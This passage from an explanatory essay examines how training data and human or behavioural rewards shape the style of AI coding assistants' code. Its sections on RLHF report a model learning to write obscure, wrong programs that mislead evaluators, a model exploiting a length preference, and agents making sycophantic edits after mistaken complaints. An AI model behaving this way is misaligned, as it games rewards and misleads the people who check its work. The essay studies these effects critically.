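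Real edits are plentiful but mostly simple, so other teams used language models to write the data. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) started from about 20,000 model-written tasks and used GPT-3.5 to make them harder over several rounds. The prompt suggested five ways: add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, require more reasoning steps, include misleading faulty code, or set stricter limits on time or memory. For example, "return the even numbers in a list" might become "return the even numbers in a list, without duplicates, in a single pass". GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers, about 78,000 in all.

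None of the five methods for rewriting tasks concerns readability. Luo and colleagues stopped adding rounds of rewriting when the model's score on a separate set of problems fell. The trained 15-billion-parameter model solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, compared with 33.6% for the model they started from. It is less clear whether the rewriting made the tasks harder. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people rated the difficulty of tasks before and after this kind of rewriting, and their ratings did not consistently increase.

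A model that keeps rewriting its own tasks may also drift into a narrow range of subjects. In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by showing the model a snippet of real open-source code and asking for a task inspired by it, which produced 75,000 examples. The snippet makes the task more realistic, but a model still writes the answer, so the style is probably the model's own.

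*SelfCodeAlign* (2024) trains a model on its own answers rather than a stronger model's. StarCoder2-15B wrote thousands of tasks and answers, taking only ideas for the tasks from human-written Python functions with docstrings (descriptions at the top of the function). The model also wrote tests, and the developers discarded answers that failed to run correctly and trained the same model on the rest. Such automatic checks take little effort, which helps explain why many more datasets filter for correctness than for style.

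Recent open recipes, such as those for Turing LLM and the contest model described earlier, use far more model-written data, with a million or more examples from stronger models. An assistant trained this way picks up the stronger model's habits, including any tendency to write long comments, unless someone removes them.

### How Llama 3's developers steered style

Meta tried to control the coding habits Llama 3 would learn from its training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples. For about a million of them, it asked the model to solve invented problems and included general rules of good programming in the prompt, which improved the solutions. Asking the model to explain its thinking in comments also helped. This may be good for correctness, but it fills the training answers with comments that a later reader may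 not need.

Each solution then went through a parser, a linter (a static analyser that also reports style problems) and tests written by the model. When a solution failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. These checks mattered because training the largest Llama 3 model on its own unchecked output had not helped and could make it worse.

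Other examples came from rejection sampling, in which developers sample several answers to a prompt and keep the best. Meta added standing instructions that asked for readable, well-documented, thorough and specific code. The paper illustrates the effect with a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. Without the instructions, the model stores every intermediate result in an array. With them, it keeps only the last two results, gives the variables clearer names and adds comments. One comment, "Base cases", sits above two lines that plainly handle the base cases. The new version uses less memory and is easier to follow, but an experienced reader would gain little from some of the added text.

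Meta also filtered this data for correctness and style. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for each, and Meta kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores then fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with hard prompts. For example, suppose half of the examples are easy and half are hard, and that 90% of the easy answers pass the filter but only 30% of the hard ones do. After filtering, 75% of the remaining examples are easy. Meta solved the problem by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Any strict style filter can remove too many hard examples in this way, and the loss would not show up in the style scores alone.

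### Cleaning the examples

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that the code smells in model-written code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggested that the training data cause them. But the tasks could also explain the correlation, since some tend to produce long parameter lists or deep nesting no matter who writes the code. A better test would change the training examples while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

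Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Clean Code, Better Models*, using about 450,000 Python functions from GitHub. SonarQube found 203,180 smells in them, about two thirds of them naming violations. The language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 then rewrote the affected code one smell at a time and removed 91.6% of them. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the original functions and, separately, on the cleaned ones. Each model then wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions it had not seen in training. The table gives the number of smells in those functions, with the number unrelated to naming in brackets.

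| Model | No further training | Original examples | Cleaned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 152 (36) | 159 (75) | 62 (23) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 126 (31) | 154 (55) | 26 (11) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 137 (32) | 167 (43) | 34 (18) |

The models picked up the style of their examples. Training on the original functions added smells, and training on the cleaned ones removed most of them. But the largest reductions were in naming. Other smells were already rare, at about three per hundred functions, and fell to between one and two. The number of overly complex functions fell from 12 to 11 for the smallest model, 11 to 6 for Qwen and 6 to 4 for the largest.

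Xue and colleagues used SonarQube both to choose what to clean and to score the result, so the experiment shows that the models learned SonarQube's rules, not that people would find the code easier to maintain. They did not test whether the 1,000 functions worked, and a function that leaves out part of its job has less code for an analyser to flag. The cleaned examples also contain a lot of code written by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

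A separate experiment gives some evidence that training on cleaned examples does not make models' code less correct. The models filled in one missing line in each of 1,000 functions, and the projects' own tests checked the result. The models passed 74% to 88% of the time after training on cleaned examples, 66% to 79% after training on the originals, and 73% to 82% with no further training.

The cleaning introduced errors. In 50 projects that had working tests, about one rewrite in eleven changed what the code did. For long parameter lists, more than one in four did. Most of the other functions had no such check, so similar errors probably remain in the training set. Xue and colleagues asked ten experienced developers about code with and without smells. The developers accepted 83% of the clean snippets as they were and wanted to refactor 77% of the snippets with smells. But they had just read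 a description of each smell, so they knew what to object to.

Tidier examples may also help a model solve more problems. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite human solutions to programming-contest problems in three steps. The model gave the variables descriptive names, then split each program into small helper functions, then added a plan in plain English at the top. The researchers ran each problem's tests on the rewritten programs and allowed up to five retries when one failed. For one of their two datasets, 94% of 98,582 programs successfully completed the first two steps.

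They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on each version. This is how often it solved introductory problems from APPS, a benchmark of contest-style tasks, in a single attempt:

| Training examples | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original human solutions | 18.7% |
| Renamed variables | 19.2% |
| Renamed and split into functions | 22.7% |
| Renamed, split and with a plan | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5's own solutions | 21.1% |

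Splitting the programs helped much more than renaming the variables. A model trained on 15% of the split programs did about as well as one trained on all the originals. The last row suggests that the gain doesn't come only from copying a stronger model. That comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-3.5 solved only about half of the problems and its prompts included examples of split programs.

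Jain and colleagues scored the trained model's code only for correctness. They had GPT-4 rate the rewritten training programs, and it found more than 99% of them helpful, but they also found simple programs where splitting added nothing. Splitting the even-numbers function, for example, might move `n % 2 == 0` into a helper called `is_even`, which gives the reader one more thing to look up. A model trained on such examples might learn to add helpers everywhere, and pass rates would not show it.

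### Selecting examples by quality

Rewriting hundreds of thousands of programs is expensive, so a team may prefer to pick the best examples it already has. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) did this to train the XCoder models in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*. They ranked examples by the complexity of the task and the quality of the answer, then went down the ranking, skipping tasks too similar to those already chosen. They measured quality by having a 70-billion-parameter model write twelve tests for each answer and counting how many the answer passed.

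The selection improved correctness. Llama 3 8B trained on 40,000 selected examples solved 16.5% of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems, compared with 11.5% after training on 40,000 random ones. With 80,000 selected examples it reached 16.8%, the same as with 320,000 random ones.

"Quality" in this work means only passing tests, not maintainability. Some steps may have favoured wordiness, because Wang and colleagues built their pool partly from the 200,000 longest samples they could find. Human edits from OctoPack made up only 0.1% of the 160,000 examples ranked most complex, even though they were the largest group among the 160,000 with the highest test scores.

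Wang and colleagues also found that several popular datasets contained near-copies of HumanEval problems. When they removed the most suspicious 3.4% of one dataset, the model's HumanEval score fell from 64.0% to 56.7%, while its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. So HumanEval results from this period are weak evidence that one way of making examples is better than another, even for correctness.

### The instruction-tuning tax

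Example answers also teach a model how much to write. Most of them are complete solutions, but a developer typing in an editor often wants only the next line or a missing condition. During pre-training, base models learn to fill gaps between existing pieces of code, which is called infilling.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder models, with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. The tuned versions were generally better at completing a function from a written description but usually worse at infilling, a loss the paper calls the instruction-tuning tax. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on one completion benchmark rose from 36% to 64%, while the score on the infilling version of HumanEval fell from 73% to 55%. The smallest Qwen model was one of the exceptions,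 improving from 43% to 62% on the same infilling benchmark.

Two of the researchers read samples of 50 failed answers to find out why they failed. On HumanEval infilling, extra or redundant code caused 10% of the failures of the base 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 48% of the tuned version's. That share stayed at 22% on a second infilling benchmark and only rose from 2% to 4% on a third. The DeepSeek models changed more consistently. The share of all their infilling answers, including correct ones, that contained a function or class definition rose from about 1% to between 13% and 17% after tuning. A new function is unlikely to belong in a gap that is a single line or a condition.

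The companies behind these models have not published their training data, so it is hard to know how much of this the example answers caused. To test this under controlled conditions, Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the 75,000 Magicoder examples, then on 110,000 WizardCoder-style examples, and tested it at twelve points during training. The average infilling score fell from 66.1 to 64.8 in the first stage and to 64.6 in the second, a total loss of about 2%. The official tuned version of the same model had lost 3% to 13%, depending on the benchmark.

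The drop was larger on BigCodeBench, a completion benchmark whose tasks use many software libraries, where the score fell from 39.7 to 27.9. On another completion benchmark, the score rose from 35.9 to 59.3. After training on the first 5% of the Magicoder examples, the model solved 82% of HumanEval, about the same as at the end of training. If a team only needs the model to follow instructions, a small set of carefully chosen examples may be enough, and would take much less work to clean than 185,000.

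### Examples do not mark what to avoid

SFT can raise the probability of the short even-numbers function, but it provides no signal that the long one is worse. A preference pair provides that signal, which is the main argument for following SFT with DPO.

Yin and colleagues tested how much this matters for style. They took 4,500 APPS problems and gathered 120,833 solutions that passed all the tests, written by people and by three larger models. For conciseness, they paired the shortest solution to each problem with the longest, measured in tokens. For complexity, they paired the solutions with the lowest and highest cyclomatic complexity. For smells, they paired a solution that Pylint had flagged with one that it had not. For SFT, they used only the better solution in each pair.

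They trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, each in three ways: SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 500 new problems. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Measure | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shorter than the reference | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |
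| Correct answers less complex than the reference | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Correct answers with no smells | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Problems with a correct, shorter answer | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Problems with a correct, less complex answer | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Problems with a correct answer and no smells | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |

The first three rows count only answers that passed all the tests. The last three give the share of problems for which at least one of the five answers was both correct and better in style. This share is closer to what a user wants, because a concise program is useful only if it works.

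Most of the change in style came from SFT, even though its training data contained no bad answers. Yin and colleagues had already compared many correct solutions and picked the shortest as the example. DPO alone changed the style much less.

Adding DPO after SFT made correct answers more likely to be short in all six models, by between 0.9 and 10.4 percentage points. On the stricter measure, it improved conciseness in four of the six models, by at most 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. SFT alone did better on complexity in five of the six models and on code smells in all six. Yin and colleagues predicted the result for smells, by the same reasoning as for correctness. They expected DPO to help with complexity, and attributed the shortfall to DPO making the code fail more often. These results only partly support their general advice to add DPO for conciseness and complexity.

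The two-stage models also trained for much longer than the SFT models. For conciseness, training took 398 minutes, compared with 166 for SFT. No SFT model trained for the same time, so some of the small gains could come from the extra training.

Yin and colleagues also propose a combined method, which adds the two losses and shifts the weight between them as the model learns:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

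Here $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of an answer. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 early in training, SFT gets 80% of the weight, and if it later rises to 0.8, DPO gets 80%. The combined method beat SFT followed by DPO on correct, shorter answers in five of the six models. For correct answers without smells, plain SFT was still better in all six.

The labels in all these pairs came from programs that counted tokens, branches or warnings, and no developers were asked which solution they would rather maintain. The shortest of many correct solutions may be short because it uses a neat idea, or because it has one-letter variable names and no comments, and a token count does not distinguish between these cases.

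## What do human judges of code reward?

A token count measures only length, but a person choosing between two programs may also care whether they work, how clear they are and how much explanation comes with them. In the best-documented open dataset on code, the answers people preferred were 19% longer than the ones they rejected. A model trained on these and similar judgements wrote more than three times as much as it had before the training.

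### How people compare two answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons collected for NVIDIA, 8,857 of them about code. The code prompts came from conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023 and then shared. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Python is the main language in 38% of the pairs.

The annotators for this portion had work experience in software engineering. About a quarter were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers. They read the conversation and both answers, rated each answer on several scales, and then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They justified the choice in a sentence or two.

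Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider two code-specific criteria: whether the code had enough comments to be readable, and whether it followed an established coding style. Annotators could search the web but could not use AI tools. The published guidelines contain no instruction to run the code, so annotators probably judged correctness in some cases only by reading it.

The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length was supposed to matter only as a tiebreaker, in favor of the shorter answer. Under these rules an annotator could still prefer the long version of the even-numbers function from the first section. Both versions work, so the choice depends on clarity, and someone who has just been asked about "sufficient comments" may find three comments clearer than none.

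Developers can also vote while they work. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two competing completions inside their code editor and records which one they take. It had collected more than 11,604 votes across ten models. These voters know the surrounding code and are about to use what they choose, and since a completion has little or no explanation around it, a chatty reply can't win them over. The resulting ranking of models differed from those produced by fixed benchmarks and by votes in chat windows, which the paper attributes to differences in the tasks and settings. But a vote comes without a reason, and it says nothing about how the code fared a month later. (Whether developers keep a suggestion is a separate signal, covered in the next section.)

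Neither project's data shows how often its judges were right. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) measured this by asking developers to pick the better program from pairs in which one was known to be more correct, faster or more secure. Their error rate ranged from 15% for correctness to 40% for security, even though they spent 23.4 person-minutes on each task. At that rate, judging 8,857 pairs would take about 3,450 hours of developers' time.

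Maintainability was not one of the three qualities tested, and it would be hard to add because there are no known correct answers to check judgments against. Security judgments can at least be checked against known vulnerabilities. If experienced developers often miss those, their quick judgments of how easily code can be changed later also deserve some caution. Unlike METR, none of the three projects assessed whether a maintainer would merge the code.

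### How much do annotators agree?

Agreement in the code portion of HelpSteer3-Preference looks excellent, with a weighted kappa of 0.897. In Kadam's experiment, agreement between two people scoring code quality was only 0.63.

Much of the difference may come from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. Suppose five annotators give a pair scores of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, where a positive score favours the second answer. The procedure keeps the three scores that agree best (+2, +2 and +1) and records their rounded average, +2. It drops the scores of the two annotators who preferred the first answer. If the three closest scores are more than two points apart, it discards the pair, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something important.

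This is a reasonable way to build a reward model, which learns little from contradictory labels. But 0.897 then measures agreement among people selected for agreeing, so it doesn't show how often experienced engineers share a taste in code. The cleaning may also remove the pairs most useful for learning about style, because annotators might disagree about two working solutions that differ only in structure.

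### How a mild preference for length grows

Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. It can enter training through annotators' ratings and grow at each later stage.

As the first section showed, RLHF can turn a mild preference into something the model does almost every time. In the code portion, preferred answers averaged 2,285 characters and rejected ones 1,914, a gap of about 370. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is 370 characters longer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model would then score the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the exact solution multiplies its odds by about 58. If the reward model has learned that more text is better, another 370 characters may raise the score by another 0.41.

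The 60% figure is invented, but Wang and colleagues measured what happened at each stage. The gap for code was 19%, the largest in the dataset, compared with 9% for general prompts and 4% for prompts in languages other than English. Preferred code answers also had more than twice as many headings and about a third more list items, not counting any inside the code.

This doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason, such as handling a case that the other one missed. The character counts also combine code, comments and explanation. But there is a hint of bias in the written justifications. Words about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", appear in 38% of the justifications for code prompts and 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues think their own instruction about comments is the likely cause.

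They next trained reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of each. In easy pairs the correct answer is the longer or more formatted one, and in hard pairs the wrong answer is. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons picked the correct answer in 94.0% of the easy pairs and 52.2% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. This drop was larger than for any other portion of the data.

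Those scores average over chat, mathematics, safety and code, so they reflect the reward model's general performance more than its preferences about code. On the benchmark's code questions it scored 65.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that these questions test only correctness and that the solutions often lack comments, while their annotators had been asked to value comments. That is a fair defence of the annotators, but it suggests a weakness in the reward model, which would be choosing between working and broken code partly by how well each is presented.

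Finally, they used reward models to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter assistant, by reinforcement learning. AI judges then scored its responses on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Each row of the table shows the results of training with a different reward model.

| Source of the reward | Mean length of answers (characters) | Score on coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3,790 | 51.7 |
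| Comparisons in other languages | 3,607 | 54.7 |
| An earlier NVIDIA reward model | 4,154 | 57.6 |
| General, science and code comparisons | 13,133 | 62.0 |

The annotators preferred answers that were 9% to 19% longer, and the model trained on their choices wrote answers about three and a half times as long. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited this preference by writing answers far longer than those the reward model was trained on. When asked to write a folk tune in a text notation for music, the model added an introduction to the notation, a line-by-line explanation, a list of software and composing tips.

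Some defend longer answers because readers can skip what they don't need more easily than ask for what is missing, and beginners may welcome the extra help. This may be true of answers to non-coding questions, but a code reviewer has to read every line that will enter the project, and extra comments and helper functions stay in the file after the conversation is over.

The table can't show how much of the higher score came from the extra length, because AI judges may themselves favour long answers (see the section on AI judges). But the earlier NVIDIA reward model produced more than half of the improvement on coding requests while making answers only 10% longer, so better answers did not have to be several times longer. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant on the code comparisons alone, or report whether the code inside the answers grew along with the text around it.

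Length bias predates this dataset. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that reward gains during RLHF came largely from longer answers. Replacing the learned reward with one based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. One of their reward models was trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, but they studied the quality of answers as a whole. Kadam considers length bias a plausible cause of wordy code but notes that the research on it did not study code quality directly.

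Human taste may not be the only reason a model's replies grow longer during training. Kadam also cites a finding that GRPO, as first published, has its own bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones.

### When a wrong answer reads well

Errors are also easier to miss in long answers. In a 2023 paper first titled *Who Answers It Better?*, Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the human answers on Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose. Twelve programmers who compared answers from both sources preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, citing how thorough and well written they were. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

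Readers in this study usually favoured the human answers, though it is sometimes cited as if they had favoured the wordy, faulty ones. But the wordy, faulty answers still won a third of the votes, which is plenty for a reward model to learn from, and programmers who missed an error had no reason to mark the answer down. The figures are out of date because the ChatGPT of 2023 made far more mistakes than current assistants do, but readers' tendency to miss errors may have changed less.

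Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training exploits that weakness. They suspected that a model rewarded for human approval might learn to give answers that look more convincing but are no more likely to be correct, and tested this on reading comprehension and programming.

For programming, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on reference solutions to APPS problems. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used tests to approximate those verdicts. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests each, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest of its problem's tests (34 on average), and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the evaluators'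 verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. The full set of tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning on this reward. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. A confident correct verdict earned $9 and a confident wrong one $1.

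After the model was trained, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14 percentage points, although the programs were barely more often correct. The students misjudged 31.3% of the untrained model's programs and 45.7% of the trained model's. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the untrained model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't approving more programs out of laziness.

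The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, both models' programs were wrong. The untrained model put its main logic in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the fault. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions, so its evaluators fell back on testing, and the program passed every test they wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, which evaluators had rejected.

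Clear code was at a disadvantage here because its fault was visible. A team that trained on verdicts like these could end up rewarding obscure code even if nobody liked it. That didn't happen in this experiment, because the training reward came from two tests rather than human judgments. Wen and colleagues also didn't ask the students about style, so the results show how hurried people misjudge correctness, not what they like in code.

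When Wen and colleagues trained the model on all the tests instead of the easiest two, its programs became correct more often and misled the evaluators much less. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. It also supports using tests to judge correctness and asking people only about what tests can't measure.

The evidence is limited because the study used a small model and ten students, who judged contest problems under time pressure. The error rate rose for nine of the ten, but with so few people the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

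### What a later review found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They read the code and report faults that they think made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit.

The worst of these concern reading comprehension. The training system cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of examples, and the reward models were never given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the model and the reward models, and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading behaviour did not appear. They ran this check for one of the two reading-comprehension set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

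The problems they found with programming were milder. The system cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A program that exceeded the limit would be incomplete and probably fail, so the limit favored dense code. This could explain part of the loss of readability, since helper functions take up tokens. If so, the limit crudely rewarded conciseness and made programs shorter but harder to follow.

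Nobody has tested this explanation. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of its effect. The original team stood by its conclusion, replying that many companies also truncate text during training. The programming result has held up better than the rest of the original findings, but it now needs a replication without the limits. The critics don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

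### What laboratories say about coding style

Companies that sell coding assistants claim to train for human taste in code. When OpenAI announced codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, in May 2025, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to produce code that closely mirrors human style and preferences for pull requests (proposed changes to a project). It also said codex-1 produced cleaner patches than its general-purpose model o3.

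The first of these is an aim, and the second is a claim about results. OpenAI illustrated the second with example patches, but its benchmark figures measured only whether the code worked. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who supplied the preferences, whether a reward model was trained on them, or what counted as clean. A patch can look clean because it is small, matches the surrounding code or has few comments, and each of these calls for a different reward.

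NVIDIA published much more about its method. Wang and colleagues report what they asked their annotators and how long the trained model's answers became. They aimed to capture the comments and coding style that matter in real software work. They left combining their code comparisons with data about correctness for future work, and suggest that other teams do it. They measured benchmark scores, length and formatting, but not whether the trained model's code was easier to read or change.

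Wang and colleagues also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models. They took this as a sign that expert judgement was still worth paying for. For maintainability, though, what experts are asked may matter as much as who they are. If an experienced engineer is asked only whether code has enough comments, a model trained on the answers will learn to add comments.

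## What can be learned from how developers use suggestions?

Developers judge an assistant's code as part of their normal work. They accept a suggestion or type past it, and later keep, rewrite or delete the code. Companies that make coding tools can record these actions and turn them into rewards for training. Several report that after this training, developers accepted more of the suggestions they were shown and kept slightly more of the code. None has shown that the code became easier to maintain, and most of the signals are recorded too early to measure that.

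### What each action reveals

Augment, a company that sells coding assistants, was an early advocate of this approach. In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) argued that an annotator might need a whole day to understand a large codebase well enough to label one suggestion, and that asking working programmers to choose between two suggestions would disrupt them. Augment instead recorded the editor's state and the sequence of text changes, and trained a reward model on those records. It used its own developers' work and data from users who had opted in.

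Dong reported that completion accuracy rose as much as it would from doubling the model's size. The article also equates the gain with using ten times as much fine-tuning data, though the figure in its chart caption is twice as much. Augment used its own benchmark and has not published the reward formula, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Each action says something different about the code:

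| Action | What it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It looked useful at a glance | Everything the developer notices later |
| Keeping it | Nobody has had a pressing reason to change it | Whether anybody has read it |
| Editing it | Something was wrong or missing | Whether the cause was style, a bug or a new plan |
| Rejecting or undoing it | The developer didn't want it just then | Whether the code itself was good |
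| Complaining in the next message | The result disappointed | Faults the developer hasn't found |

Whether developers keep a suggestion is a stronger signal than whether they accept it, because they may change their minds after accepting. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor measures this. (The editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Cursor's "Keep Rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals.

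But the long even-numbers function from the first section could stay in a project for years, because it works and nobody has a reason to open the file. Code can even survive because it is bad, since developers may avoid changing a tangled function they don't understand. A well-separated function is easy to replace when requirements change.

Edits could be the most useful signal for style. If a developer accepts a long function and then shortens it, the two versions form a preference pair labelled by someone who knows the project. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes logs from Google's internal editor that record a developer's instruction, the model's output and whether the developer accepted, rejected or rewrote it. Google manually curated these logs and used them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as preference pairs.

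Cursor uses a language model to check the developer's next message for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz count moving on to the next feature as a good sign and pasting in a stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) as a bad one. Both examples concern whether the code works, and a developer who moves on may not have read the code.

Complaints can also be wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, without the paper's remedy, coding agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. In a system like Cursor's, one mistaken complaint could therefore count against good code twice, first because the user sent a dissatisfied message and again because the agent then changed the code.

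### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor has published a simple example of how to build a reward from these actions. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit, and in September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Many suggestions were distracting, because often nobody could have guessed what the developer would do next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

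$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15, so the model does better to show nothing in the second case. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains on this reward with a policy gradient, the general method behind PPO and GRPO:

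$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ the state of the developer's code, $a$ what the model does (a suggestion, or none) and $r$ the reward. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the current model. Each update makes the old data stale, so before the next update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, but a developer normally sees only one suggestion.

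The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300. The new one would show 790, and developers would accept 303. Acceptances would barely change, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Developers would welcome that, but it doesn't mean the code they accepted was any better.

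GitHub Copilot's next-edit suggestions predict changes near the cursor, such as renaming a variable in the remaining places after the developer has renamed it once. In November 2025, GitHub described how it trained the model behind them. It first tried pull requests, which show how code looked after review but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or when to leave the developer alone. The resulting model was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary language model.

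GitHub then recorded editing sessions by internal volunteers and used them for SFT. A small set of carefully chosen edits worked better than a larger, less curated one. The resulting model was the first to beat the ordinary ones, but the examples did not teach it what a bad suggestion looks like, and GitHub had far more unlabelled code than recorded edits. GitHub therefore added reinforcement learning on the unlabelled code, with a large reasoning model grading whether each edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. With this grader, training no longer requires a record of what the developer did next.

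GitHub compared each release with the version in use at the time. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that both show relative changes and that developers had the same number of opportunities to see a suggestion with either version.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
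| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release seems to have increased the number of edits that developers accepted. The next two releases mostly removed suggestions that developers did not want. GitHub had aimed to do this in May, after some developers complained that the model was too eager, though others had asked for a more assertive one.

A team can raise the acceptance rate without retraining the model that writes the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested small classifiers that decide which suggestions to display in JetBrains editors. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, filtering raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of code that came from completion. A higher acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to write better code.

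### Counting the characters that people keep

GitHub had a related problem with Copilot's ordinary completions, which fill in code at the cursor. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise other measures too, including the number of characters that developers accept and do not later delete.

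This measure has the opposite weakness, because it favors longer code. Not counting indentation, the body of the short even-numbers function has 41 characters and the body of the long one has 230. If developers accepted and kept the short one 40% of the time and the long one 20%, the short one would still score lower, at 16 retained characters per suggestion against 46.

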